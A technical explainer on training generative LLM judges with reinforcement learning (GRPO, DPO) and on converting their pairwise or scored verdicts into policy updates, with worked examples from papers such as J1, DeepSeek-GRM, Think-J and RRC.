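Developers can train the judge with reinforcement learning by treating it as a policy. They give it a pair of responses whose label they know, sample a group of written judgements, and reward each one with 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then computes each judgement's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If six of eight judgements are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct judgement has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A lucky guess still earns the reward, but guessing earns less on average than reasoning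 that is usually right.

This method needs reliable labels but no examples of reasoning to imitate. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made its labels without human raters. For 17,000 chat prompts, a model altered the user's instruction and answered the altered version, and the researchers labelled that answer as worse. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was one with the wrong result.

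Labels like these mostly teach a judge to detect mistakes. Training raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter version of J1 from 65.7% to 72.9% on questions with checkable answers, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on pairs where people had chosen the reply they preferred. The 8-billion-parameter version gained about 4 points on both.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM that can read any number of responses at once. It first writes principles suited to the question, then uses them to criticise each response, and finally gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The judge receives a reward of 1 if it scores the best response above all the others, and −1 otherwise. When it sees only one response, it must give exactly the labelled score to earn the 1.

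Reinforcement learning alone raised the judge's average across several benchmarks from 66.1% to 68.7%. Fine-tuning it first on filtered examples of its own judgements raised the result to 69.9%, and leaving out the principles cut it to 67.5%. The judge wrote some of those examples after being told which response was best, and Liu and colleagues noticed that it then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. Mahan and colleagues' judges had also generalised badly when trained on reasoning written with the answer already given.

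Because the judge's text varies each time, developers can also raise accuracy by sampling more than once. Adding up the scores from 32 samples raised the average to 71.0%, partly because a sum of 32 scores can separate responses that a ten-point scale would leave tied. Using a second model to discard poor critiques raised it to 72.8%. Repeated sampling doesn't help a scalar model, which gives the same score every time. Even so, the scalar model that Liu and colleagues trained for comparison did better on questions with checkable answers, scoring 66.7% against 59.8% for a single DeepSeek-GRM judgement.

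*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training a judge on the same data, and tests them on RewardBench. Training started with 707 difficult pairs, for which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written out its thinking, and then used 9,800 pairs in all. In the offline method, a second model writes reasoning for the verdict the judge did not give, and the judge trains with DPO on the right and wrong versions. The online method is GRPO.

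| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 707 examples only | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Imitating correct reasoning | 74.8% | 79.8% |
| Offline, with DPO | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| Online, with GRPO | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| Scalar reward model | 83.9% | 77.3% |

Imitating correct reasoning on the full dataset was no better than stopping after the 707 examples. Both methods that also used wrong reasoning did clearly better than imitation alone. GRPO's advantage over scalar models is less clear, since it scored 8 points higher with one base model but only 0.2 higher with the other.

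Details of the reward can matter as much as the choice of method. Huang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for judgements in the wrong format. Without this penalty, the score of a 32-billion-parameter version fell from 90.5% to 79.4%. They also tried adding a reward term based on how strongly the judge preferred the winner, which raised the larger model's score by a point but lowered the smaller model's.

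### Four recipes for the same judge

The widest gap between methods comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, in which Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. This model was their *gold evaluator*, a stronger model that researchers treat as the true standard and keep out of the policy's reward. They then used it to label about 21,800 more pairs and trained smaller judges to predict those labels.

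For a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, the researchers tried three ways of training:

| Recipe | Agreement with the gold evaluator |
|---|---|
| No training | 60.0% |
| Bootstrapping on its own correct reasoning | 60.7% |
| Imitating the reasoning of a 32B model | 64.7% |
| GRPO on verdicts | 83.2% |

With 1,000 test pairs, each of the lower figures has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gain from bootstrapping could be chance, but the gain from GRPO is too large to be. Raychev and colleagues don't present this as an exhaustive comparison, and a better-tuned version of the other recipes might do better. But the order agrees with the results from Mahan and colleagues and from Think-J.

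The 83.2% is the judge's rate of agreement with the gold evaluator, which is another model. The gold evaluator matched the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and votes are a rough measure of how good a story is. GRPO made the judge good at predicting the gold evaluator's verdicts, including its mistakes. Reasoning judges were more accurate than verdict-only judges at every size tested, but the verdict-only judges usually trained better policies, as measured by the gold evaluator.

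### A bonus that cancels

Raychev and colleagues also wanted their reasoning judges to give the same verdict on a pair in either order. They sampled eight judgements of each pair in each order and took the majority verdict for each order. If both majority verdicts were correct, every correct judgement received a reward of 2 instead of 1.

This bonus has practically no effect under GRPO. Write a_i for the ordinary reward of judgement i, which is 1 or 0. With the bonus, the reward is c · a_i, where c is 2 for groups that earned the bonus and 1 for the others. All the judgements in a group have the same c. If the ordinary rewards have mean ā and standard deviation s, the new ones have mean c · ā and standard deviation c · s, and the advantage is

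A_i = (c · a_i − c · ā) / (c · s) = (a_i − ā) / s

The factor c cancels. In the group with six correct judgements out of eight, the rewards become 2 and 0, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so the advantages are still 0.58 and −1.73. The bonus only makes the small constant in the denominator effectively half as large. Raychev and colleagues give this derivation themselves and don't attribute any of the gain from GRPO to the bonus.

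GRPO also ignores any constant added to every reward in a group, so a reward of 1 or −1, as in DeepSeek-GRM, produces the same advantages as J1's 1 or 0. Whitehouse and colleagues tried adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts to J1 and found slightly worse results overall, with changes on individual benchmarks ranging from −6.3 points, on a test with 205 pairs, to +2.9. If every judgement counts as either right or wrong, the two versions gave GRPO the same advantages, and the changes were probably just variation between training runs. Gaps of a few points between other judges could have the same cause, at least on small benchmarks.

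A consistency reward has no effect if it only multiplies a group's rewards by a positive constant. Whitehouse and colleagues tried a stricter rule, under which the judge earns 1 only if it is right in both orders. A correct verdict can then lose its reward, and this multiplication by zero doesn't cancel out as a positive constant does. Under this rule, the share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7% on questions with checkable answers, while accuracy in either single order stayed at 58% to 59%. Training on both orders without the rule had not changed the share.

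The grouping can prevent GRPO from correcting position bias at all. A judge that always picks the interaction shown first gets all eight judgements right in one order and all eight wrong in the other. If each order forms its own group, the rewards within each group are identical, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't reduce the bias. If the developer normalised the 16 rewards together, the correct judgements would have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. The update would then make the judge less likely to pick the first interaction when the second is better.

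### Scoring one interaction after training on pairs

Pairwise judging requires many comparisons when there are many candidates. Comparing every pair of 100 candidates takes 4,950 comparisons, or 9,900 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while a judge that scores one interaction at a time needs 100 judgements. Schemes that use fewer comparisons, such as knockout tournaments, leave most pairs uncompared.

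Most training data consists of choices between two interactions, which makes it harder to train a model to score each interaction separately. Scalar reward models can use this data by learning from the difference between two scores. A generative judge writes its score as text, and developers can't pass a gradient back through a sampled number as they can through a scalar output. However, they can have the judge score the two interactions separately and reward it when the preferred one gets the higher score.

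Whitehouse and colleagues used the simplest method, a single-output judge that scores each response from 0 to 10 without seeing the other. In training, it earns a reward of 1 if the better response gets the higher score. On questions with checkable answers, the 8-billion-parameter version scored the correct response higher in 53.8% of pairs and tied the two in 9.4%. The best pairwise version chose the correct response in both orders in 43.9% of pairs and changed its verdict when the order was swapped in 28.7%. Most of the gap in accuracy comes from how ties and contradictory verdicts are counted. If each counts as half right, the figures are 58.5% for the single-output judge and 58.3% for the pairwise one. The two were therefore about equally accurate, but the single-output judge gave a definite answer more often.

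*IRPM* describes a method that rewards each sampled score separately. For every training pair, the judge writes four critiques of the better response and four of the worse one, each ending in a score. A score for the better response earns 1 if it is above the worse response's average score, and −1 otherwise. A score for the worse response earns 1 if it is below the better response's average.

Suppose the better response gets 8, 7.5, 7 and 6, and the worse one gets 7.5, 6, 5.5 and 5. The averages are 7.1 and 6. The first three scores for the better response earn 1, and the 6 earns −1 because it is not above the worse response's average. The 7.5 for the worse response also earns −1 because it is above the better response's average. GRPO normalises the two groups separately, so the judge learns which critiques of the better response were too harsh and which critiques of the worse one were too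 generous.

The researchers also tried what seems a more natural reward, the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the two scores, but training collapsed. That probability keeps rising as the gap between the scores grows, so the judge could always increase its reward by widening the gap, even after every score was on the correct side. GRPO's division by the standard deviation made the problem worse. With the simpler rule, once all the scores are on the correct side, they all receive a reward of 1 and the pair no longer changes the judge.

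With the same 21,000 human-labelled pairs and the same 32-billion-parameter base model, the method in *IRPM* averaged 77.1% on two benchmarks, compared with 77.7% for a pairwise generative judge and 71.6% for a scalar reward model. The written critique helped, since training a smaller judge to give only a score lowered its average from 74.0% to 71.6%. Dropping pairs with only a slight human preference also helped.

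Ties are a weakness of written scores. The 32-billion-parameter judge gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of pairs. Averaging eight samples cut this to 0.5% and raised accuracy across four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%, but judging then took eight times as much computation.

*IRPM* saves time, but less than the count of comparisons suggests. Training its judge took 82 hours, against 60 for a pairwise judge, and training a policy with it took 47 hours, against 108, for totals of 129 and 168 hours. A scalar reward model needed only 59 hours for both stages, so a developer who chooses a generative judge for its written critiques and accuracy still spends more than twice as many hours on training.

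Another problem with separate scoring is that the judge may apply different standards to different responses, for example by rewarding one essay for its brevity and another for its detail. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *CE-RM* by having the judge write its criteria before it sees any response. The judge then scores every response to that query against the same criteria, though it may adjust a score for something they don't cover. Scores run from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. The researchers found that finer steps, such as a tenth of a point, often produced scores with little basis in the evidence.

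In a preliminary test with Qwen3-Max, a large model not trained for the purpose, shared criteria beat criteria written separately for each response by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two responses per query, 1.0 on one with four and 1.5 on one with six. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, but the trend fits the idea that inconsistent standards do more harm as the number of responses grows.

To train their own judge, which has 4 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues sample four sets of criteria for each query. Under each set, the judge scores the better response twice and the worse response twice. The reward for a set of criteria is the share of the four possible comparisons in which the better response scored higher. If the better response gets 8 and 7 and the worse one gets 7 and 5.5, the reward is 0.75, because the two 7s tie. The reward for each evaluation is the share of the other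 response's two evaluations against which it ranks the responses correctly. GRPO normalises the rewards for the criteria, the evaluations of the better response and the evaluations of the worse one separately, because the judge wrote these three kinds of output from different prompts.

The resulting judge averaged 77.4% on five benchmarks. With two sets of criteria and four evaluations of each response, which takes almost as many samples, it averaged 74.4%, so varying the criteria seems to help more than repeating the scoring. Hu and colleagues used only 5,700 pairs for reinforcement learning, but they also relied on Qwen3-Max. It wrote the examples for the first stage of training, and they kept only pairs that it had judged correctly under at least one set of its own criteria.

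## How verdicts become a policy update

To update a policy, developers need either a number for each sampled output or pairs of outputs with the better one marked. Judges produce soft labels, scores out of ten, or written verdicts. Several methods turn these into an update, and they differ in how often they call the judge and how much of its information reaches the policy.

### Distilling the labels into a reward model

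Developers can limit the judge to labeling pairs before reinforcement learning begins, and fit a scalar reward model to those labels. Lee and colleagues then train the policy on the usual objective, with a weight of 0.95 on the reward and 0.05 on the KL penalty.

Each pair requires two calls to the judge, one for each order, and the number of calls doesn't grow with the length of training. Developers can therefore use a very large judge.

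The drawback is that the reward model goes stale as the policy's outputs move away from those it was trained on. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the average summary grew from 132 characters before reinforcement learning to 164 afterwards. A reward model fitted mostly to summaries of the earlier length would have to extrapolate. If the longer summaries in its training data were usually better, it might keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped improving the summaries. A prompted judge also has to score unfamiliar outputs, but it was not fitted to the earlier summaries.

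Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, tested how much this matters. They trained two policies with online DPO (explained below), one on fresh verdicts from the largest PaLM 2 model and the other on scores from a reward model distilled from that model's labels. When Gemini Pro compared the two policies, the one trained with the reward model won less than 30% of the time. Both used the same update rule, so the gap came from the source of the labels. Staleness may not explain the whole gap, because Guo and colleagues followed Lee and colleagues' training procedure, which uses a reward model much smaller than the judge. Retraining the reward model alongside the policy would help separate the effect of staleness from that of size, but they considered it too complicated and costly.

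### Asking for a score during training

In Lee and colleagues' direct method, the prompt tells the judge that it is an expert rater, that 1 is awful and 10 is perfect, and ends with "SCORE:". The reward is based on the weighted mean described earlier, with the ten probabilities rescaled to add up to 1:

s(x, y) = Σ i · P(i | x, y), for i from 1 to 10

Suppose the judge gives one summary a probability of 0.2 for a score of 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.3 for an 8, so the mean is 7.1. Another summary gets 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for the same scores, so its mean is 7.3. If the judge gave only its most likely score, both summaries would get a 7 and the difference would be lost. Lee and colleagues then rescale the mean to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, 7.1 becomes 0.36 and 7.3 becomes 0.40. The judge scores each output separately, so this method takes one call per output and there is no order to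 swap.

The direct method used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of the baseline, the policy before reinforcement learning, 74% of the time. A policy trained on distilled labels from a judge of the same size beat the baseline 68% of the time. Raters preferred the direct method's summaries to the distilled version's 60% of the time. Length accounted for part of these preferences, and correcting for it reduced the three figures to 65%, 59% and 56%. On helpfulness, the direct method beat the baseline 66% of the time, even though the judge was the same model as the initial policy.

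Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring outperforms distilled labels because the judge's opinion reaches the policy without an intermediate model, and because there is no reward model to go stale as the policy changes. The accuracy figures fit the second explanation better. The distilled reward model matched 66.4% of held-out human choices, while the judge that labelled its training data had matched 62.7% of a different sample, so distillation doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy on the kind of pair the reward model was trained on. Direct scoring may also have an advantage because it rates one summary at a time and so avoids order effects. The distilled labels came from pairwise judging, where this small model contradicted itself on 56% of pairs when the order changed.

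The method depends on the judge spreading its probability over several scores, but a judge that reasons before scoring usually puts most of it on one. *RRC* describes a judge trained to reason about a single reply and then label its quality, with the probability of the positive label as the reward. That probability was below 0.1 for 42% of replies and above 0.9 for 46%. If every reply in a group gets between 0.98 and 0.99, GRPO still turns those small differences into advantages as large as those from widely spread rewards.

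### Rewarding wins within the group

GRPO already compares each output with others for the same prompt, so a judge that compares pairs seems a natural fit. The judge compares every pair in a group of G outputs, and each output's reward is its win rate:

r_i = (number of the other outputs that y_i beats) / (G − 1)

*Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) describes win rates as the reward in Pref-GRPO, a method for training image generators. These win rates go into the standard GRPO update unchanged.

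If the judge places four replies in a strict order, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. These have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.373, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Any strict order of four gives these values, so four replies of nearly equal quality get the same advantages as an excellent one, a decent one, a poor one and a useless one.

Scores have part of this problem too, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the overall scale. Win rates also remove the spacing between replies. In a group with one good reply and three bad ones, for example, win rates don't show how much better the good reply is than the others.

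| Reply | Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1.69 | 1 | 1.34 |
| B | 3 | −0.24 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| C | 2 | −0.56 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| D | 1 | −0.88 | 0 | −1.34 |

The update makes the bad reply B less likely if it uses scores, but more likely if it uses win rates, because B beat two replies that were even worse.

Replacing each win with the judge's probability doesn't help with near-ties if the advantages are still divided by the group's standard deviation. Average probabilities of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47 again give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the replies are equally good and the differences are random, these advantages mostly cancel out over many groups, but they add up if the judge has a consistent bias in near-ties, such as favoring longer replies.

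It isn't clear how much the lost spacing matters in practice. *GOPO* (2026) replaces a scalar reward model's scores with their ranks, which discards the same information. When used to train a 4-billion-parameter policy on general conversation, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward at an earlier step, and the policy from that step won 52% of comparisons with the final GRPO policy. One explanation is that the gaps between a reward model's scores are too noisy to be useful.

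Win rates also can't show whether the policy is improving. Each comparison produces exactly one win, so the average win rate in a group stays at 0.5 throughout training. *Tournament-GRPO* therefore uses the reward curve only to check that the reward computation is working, and measures progress on an outside benchmark.

*Tournament-GRPO* compares win rates with direct scores as rewards for writing long research reports, with eight reports per prompt. The untrained policy scored 32.1 on the benchmark. With a single judge score per report as the reward, GRPO reached 38.6 after one pass through the data and fell back to 32.1 after the second. With win rates, it reached 46.3 and then 50.6. GDPO, which also scores each report separately but on several criteria, finished at 50.7, so separate scoring can also work. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct supplied both the rewards and the benchmark scores, so these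 figures partly measure how well each policy learned to write reports that this model rates highly.

### Online DPO

Online DPO needs no number for each output, because the policy trains directly on the judge's choice between two of its replies. Guo and colleagues, who introduced the version that uses AI feedback, use the DPO loss:

L = −log sigmoid( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

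The verdict affects the loss only by determining which reply is labeled y⁺ (preferred) and which is labeled y⁻. If the judge had chosen the other reply, the labels would swap and the update would push in the opposite direction. The loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss for a reward model, with β times the log-ratio in place of the score, so the policy acts as its own reward model.

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, both log-ratios are 0, and the loss is 0.69. If the policy later becomes eight times as likely as the reference to write the preferred reply and half as likely to write the other, the bracket is ln 8 + ln 2, or 2.77. With β at 0.1, the sigmoid gives 0.57 and the loss is 0.56. The push is proportional to 1 minus the sigmoid, so it has fallen from 0.50 to 0.43. This is how the loss restrains the policy without a separate KL penalty. With β at 0.02,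 the default in Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the same movement reduces the push only to 0.49, so the policy can drift much further from the reference before the push weakens as much.

The replies and the judge's verdict both depend on the policy, but developers can't differentiate through sampled text or a judge's choice. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the replies and verdict as fixed data and compute the gradient only through the probabilities in the loss.

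They had the judge score each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the verdict changed with the order, the pair still got the label of the more confident verdict. Raychev and colleagues use judges that return only a choice, so they count each order as a vote for one reply or the other, add the two votes, and discard the pair if the sum is zero. If 30% of verdicts changed with the order, about 134 of the 192 pairs in a batch would remain. The discarded pairs aren't a random sample, since verdicts change most often when the two replies are close. An unreadable verdict counts as zero, so a pair with one readable and one unreadable verdict is kept even though the effect of order was never checked.

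Each prompt requires only two replies and two judge calls, but the judge must provide new verdicts throughout training. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 steps, or roughly 256,000 samples, to visibly change a policy's behaviour, which would be impractical with people answering in real time.

In a four-way comparison of Reddit summaries, human raters preferred the online DPO summary 58% of the time, ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF with a distilled reward model 3%. The rest were ties. The online policy wrote longer summaries, which raters tend to like, but it also scored higher among summaries of similar length. The comparison with ordinary DPO changes both the source of the feedback and the source of the replies, because ordinary DPO learned from human choices between replies that other models had often written.

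The loss discards the strength of the judge's preference, so a 51% verdict trains the policy the same way as a 99% verdict. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticises online AI feedback for this reason and trains on the judge's scores instead. Developers could also keep the pair and use a soft label, with the same cross-entropy loss that reward models use.

### Making group comparisons cheaper

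Comparing all 28 pairs among eight outputs takes a lot of compute, and judging each pair in both orders doubles it. The compute for full comparison also grows quadratically with the number of outputs. *ArenaRL* (2026) describes this as intractable when training agents, whose runs can be very long, and uses a knockout tournament instead.

A knockout among eight outputs takes seven comparisons: four in the first round, two in the second and one in the final. In *Tournament-GRPO*, an output earns one point per win, so the winner gets 3, the losing finalist 2, two outputs get 1, and the other four get 0. The second-best output has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round, in which case it gets 0, the same as the worst output. *ArenaRL* found that the results of ordinary tournaments depend heavily on the initial pairings, and uses seeding to reduce that dependence.

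*Tournament-GRPO* instead repeats the tournament with new random pairings and adds up the points. Three repeats take 21 comparisons, still fewer than the 28 needed to compare all pairs. The model trained with three repeats scored 52.3 on the benchmark after one pass through the data, against 42.4 with a single tournament and 46.3 with win rates over all pairs. After the second pass, the score with three repeats fell to 47.8, while the score with four rose to 55.0. Differences this large between neighbouring settings suggest that scores vary a lot between training runs, so the results don't show which number of repeats is best.

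*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses a still simpler scheme. It splits the group at random into separate pairs and judges each pair in both orders, so eight replies need eight calls. If the two verdicts on a pair disagree, it drops both replies from the update. The shortest winner gets the largest reward. The drawback is that a reply's reward depends on a single opponent, so a good reply paired with a better one counts as a loser.

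### Keeping the strength of a preference

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, compare all pairs but ask for more than a winner. One version of their judge reasons at length and then gives a whole number from −3 to 3, excluding 0, for the direction and strength of its preference. They write d_ij for the strength with which output i beats output j (negative if it loses) and compute the advantage directly:

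A_i = Σ_j d_ij / √( G / (2(G − 1)) · Σ_ij d_ij² )

GRPO's formula can be rewritten in terms of differences between rewards. An output's reward minus the group's mean reward equals the average difference between its reward and the reward of each output in the group, so the formula doesn't require the individual rewards.

In the group with one good reply and three bad ones, suppose that A beats each of the others by 3, B beats C and D by 1, and C beats D by 1. The sums are 9, −1, −3 and −5, and the advantages are 1.42, −0.16, −0.47 and −0.79. B's advantage is negative, as it was with scores. The overall scale is still lost, because a strict order gives the same advantages whether every verdict has a strength of 1 or 3.

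The other version of the judge only names a winner. Hong and colleagues then set the strength to 1 divided by the length of the judge's reasoning in tokens, because they expect a judge to reason longer when the choice is close. A verdict after 500 tokens therefore counts four times as much as one after 2,000. But a judge may reason at length because the question is hard, even if one answer is clearly wrong, and the rule would then give too little weight to an important difference.

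The experiment used groups of four replies, which need six comparisons, and 8-billion-parameter models, because larger groups and models would have been too expensive. On AlpacaEval 2, where a model compares replies with those of a reference system, a policy trained with a scalar reward model won 27.5% of comparisons after a correction for length. The policies trained with generative judges and the pairwise update won between 31.6% and 31.9%. Without the correction, these policies won between 40% and 47%, and the one with the highest figure also wrote the longest replies. The experiment changed the judge and the update together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the pairwise update.

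### Comparing with a fixed reference reply

Another way to avoid comparing all pairs is to give every output the same opponent. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, use one reference reply y* per prompt and reward each output with its probability of beating it, averaged over both orders:

r(y) = ½ · [ P(y beats y*, with y shown first) + P(y beats y*, with y* shown first) ]

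A reply identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5, whatever the judge's position bias. Each output requires two calls to the judge. Because the reference stays fixed, the average reward rises as the policy improves.

The reward flattens out once an output is far better than the reference. Raising the judge's log-odds from 0 to 1 increases the win probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising them from 3 to 4 increases it only from 0.95 to 0.98. Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage because training concentrates on prompts where the policy hasn't clearly beaten the reference, and the policy gains less from exploiting the judge on the others. They use PPO. GRPO would undo much of the effect by enlarging small reward differences again.

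The reference can be a model's reply instead of a person's. Xu and colleagues sampled several replies from the initial policy and kept the one that a scalar reward model scored highest. The trained policy's overall benchmark score was 39.2 with a single random reply as the reference, 40.7 with the best of 5, 41.7 with the best of 30 and 41.2 with the best of 50. They attribute the final drop to errors in the reward model's highest scores, although half a point could also be chance. Using the worst of 5 gave 40.1, which is still higher than with a random reply. They say this is because a random reply is strong for some prompts and weak for others, so a win over it doesn't always mean the same thing.

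In the main test, on a 70-billion-parameter policy, pairwise PPO scored 52.3 on an internal benchmark against 50.9 for standard PPO. It also did better on six of eight public benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two. The judge was trained on about 262,000 human-labelled pairs, so these results are evidence about the policy update, not about AI labels.

*RRC* extends the idea to several opponents, called anchors, which a frozen reference policy generates in advance. An output's reward is proportional to the number of anchors it beats. The paper also tests a reward based on how many other outputs in the same group an output beats. In both cases the judge can vote several times on each pair. If the verdicts within a group form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method overrides the verdicts with the least support.

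These are the results on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and judge. In the second row, the opponent is the reply the policy gives when it always picks the most likely token.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 8.2 |
| Probability of beating one reply | 35.8% | 10.5 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 13.2 |
| Wins against 8 anchors | 39.4% | 10.6 |
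| Wins within the group, 8 votes per pair | 40.0% | 15.2 |
| Wins against 8 anchors, 8 votes per pair | 41.3% | 11.8 |

With a smaller judge and the same number of calls for each method, repeated votes against the single reply gave 32.8%, wins within the group 36.4% and wins against anchors 35.8%, so extra judging alone doesn't explain the gain. A judge that reasons first gives a probability close to 0 or 1. A reply compared with one opponent therefore effectively gets one of two rewards, and repeating the comparison mostly gives the same result. A reply compared with eight anchors can get any of nine rewards, depending on how many it beats. The benchmark's evaluator was another language model, so human evaluators may see a smaller difference or none.

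Anchors save calls only when there are few of them, although *RRC* presents them as the option that takes less compute. Comparing m outputs with n anchors takes m × n calls, while comparing the outputs with each other takes m(m − 1)/2. With eight of each, as in the main experiments, that is 64 calls against 28. Yet *RRC* reports fewer hours with anchors, and writing them in advance doesn't explain why more calls took less time. Also, once the policy beats all eight anchors every time, every output gets the same reward and the policy stops learning from that prompt.

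*RRC* found that results were stable when each win was worth between 0.05 and 0.5 points and got worse above 1. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this multiplier if wins were the only reward. The paper suggests that large values amplify noise, but a simpler explanation is that policies that reasoned before replying also received 1 point for using the required format, so the multiplier changed how much wins counted relative to format. At 0.1 per win, an output that beats all seven others gets 0.7 for its wins, less than it gets for the format. At 10 per win it gets 70, and the format hardly counts.

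The table below compares the methods for eight outputs to one prompt. Online DPO normally uses two outputs, so the table treats the eight as four pairs.

| Method | Judge calls | Rewards an output can get |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled reward model | none during training | any number |
| Direct score | 8 | any number in a range |
| Win rate over all pairs, one order | 28 | 8 values |
| One knockout tournament | 7 | 4 values |
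| One reference reply, both orders | 16 | any probability |
| Eight anchors, one order | 64 | 9 values |
| Online DPO, both orders | 8 | preferred or not |

### One verdict for a long interaction

All these methods judge the finished output, but the policy produced it one token at a time, and an agent may have made dozens of tool calls along the way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. DPO does much the same. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the loss pushes up every token of the preferred reply with equal weight. If an agent makes a useless tool call in a winning run, the update makes that call more likely.

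Such errors cancel out only if runs with the useless call lose more often. Suppose half of all runs contain the call, and these runs win 45% of the time while the others win 55%. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, each advantage is about 1 or −1, but the average advantage for runs with the call is only −0.1. It would take about 100 runs with the call for this average to be as large as its standard error.

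A value model can distribute the verdict less evenly. It estimates the final reward from the text so far, and Lee and colleagues subtract this estimate from the actual reward at each token. For example, a three-step run might end with a reward of 0.8, after estimates of 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after a good first step, and 0.2 after a mistake in the second. Subtracting each estimate from 0.8 gives the steps advantages of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, so the update still slightly reinforces the mistake because the run ended well.

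Using the change in the estimate at each step gives 0.2, −0.5 and 0.6, which penalises the mistake. PPO usually blends the two approaches with a parameter λ, which sets how much later changes count towards earlier steps. Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.95, which gives 0.27, 0.07 and 0.60, close to the results of plain subtraction. With a lower λ, the penalty would fall more precisely on the mistake, but the result would depend more on the value model, which has to learn its estimates from the same final verdicts.

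Comparing with a reference reply makes those estimates harder, because the value model has to predict whether an unfinished reply will beat that reference. Xu and colleagues found that the value model did better when its input included the reference, even though the policy's input doesn't. In a smaller model, including it raised the reasoning score from 36.8 to 39.5 and the coding score from 15.8 to 18.9. Part of the gap may come from how they trained the version without the reference. Its targets came from a scalar model whose score differences had to match the judge's win probabilities, which is impossible for two identical replies because the difference is 0 and the probability is 0.5.

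## Preferences that no single score can represent

A scalar reward model puts every reply to a prompt on one scale. This works only if preferences are *transitive*, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When preferences are probabilities, preferring A to B means choosing A more than half the time. Suppose A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. These preferences form a cycle, so the three replies can't be ordered from best to worst.

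### Why no scores fit a cycle

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 2/3 requires a gap of ln 2, or 0.69, between the two scores. The cycle therefore requires

r_A − r_B = 0.69
r_B − r_C = 0.69
r_C − r_A = 0.69

Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left sides add up to 0. The right sides add up to 2.08, so no three scores can satisfy all three equations. Any other formula in which the higher-scoring option always wins more than half the time would also fail, because the cycle would need r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A, which is impossible.

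Training still produces scores. If the data contains each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair. If the data compares A with B twice as often as it compares the other pairs, the best fit puts A 0.13 above C and C 0.13 above B, even though C beats A two times in three. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove more generally in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that when no scores fit exactly, the fitted scores depend on which replies the training data sampled.

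Training the policy then magnifies this accident. With a KL penalty of 0.1 and a reference model that writes the three replies equally often, the policy with the highest penalised reward writes A 75% of the time, C 20% and B 5%. Raters would prefer C to this policy's output 62% of the time.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

A cycle can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one person ranks the replies A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. The first and third prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. If the developer asks one of them at random about each pair, the probability of getting each preference in the cycle is 2/3. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed this voting paradox in 1785.

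The three "people" can also be three criteria that one judge applies, such as accuracy, brevity and tone. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between cycles caused by combining several objectives into one verdict and cycles caused by inconsistent rankings on a single objective. A judge that applies a written rubric can produce both kinds.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, for one probabilistic model of preferences, that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of replies grows. The proof splits the replies into separate groups of three, each with some minimum chance of a cycle. If that chance were 5%, 30 replies would contain a cycle at least 40% of the time. But many cycles are harmless. If a fourth reply, D, beats A, B and C, the policy can write D.

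### What each update does with the cycle

A pairwise judge can give a separate probability for every pair of replies. Eight replies have 28 such probabilities, but eight scores have only seven independent differences. A scalar reward model therefore loses some of the judge's preferences, including cycles in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

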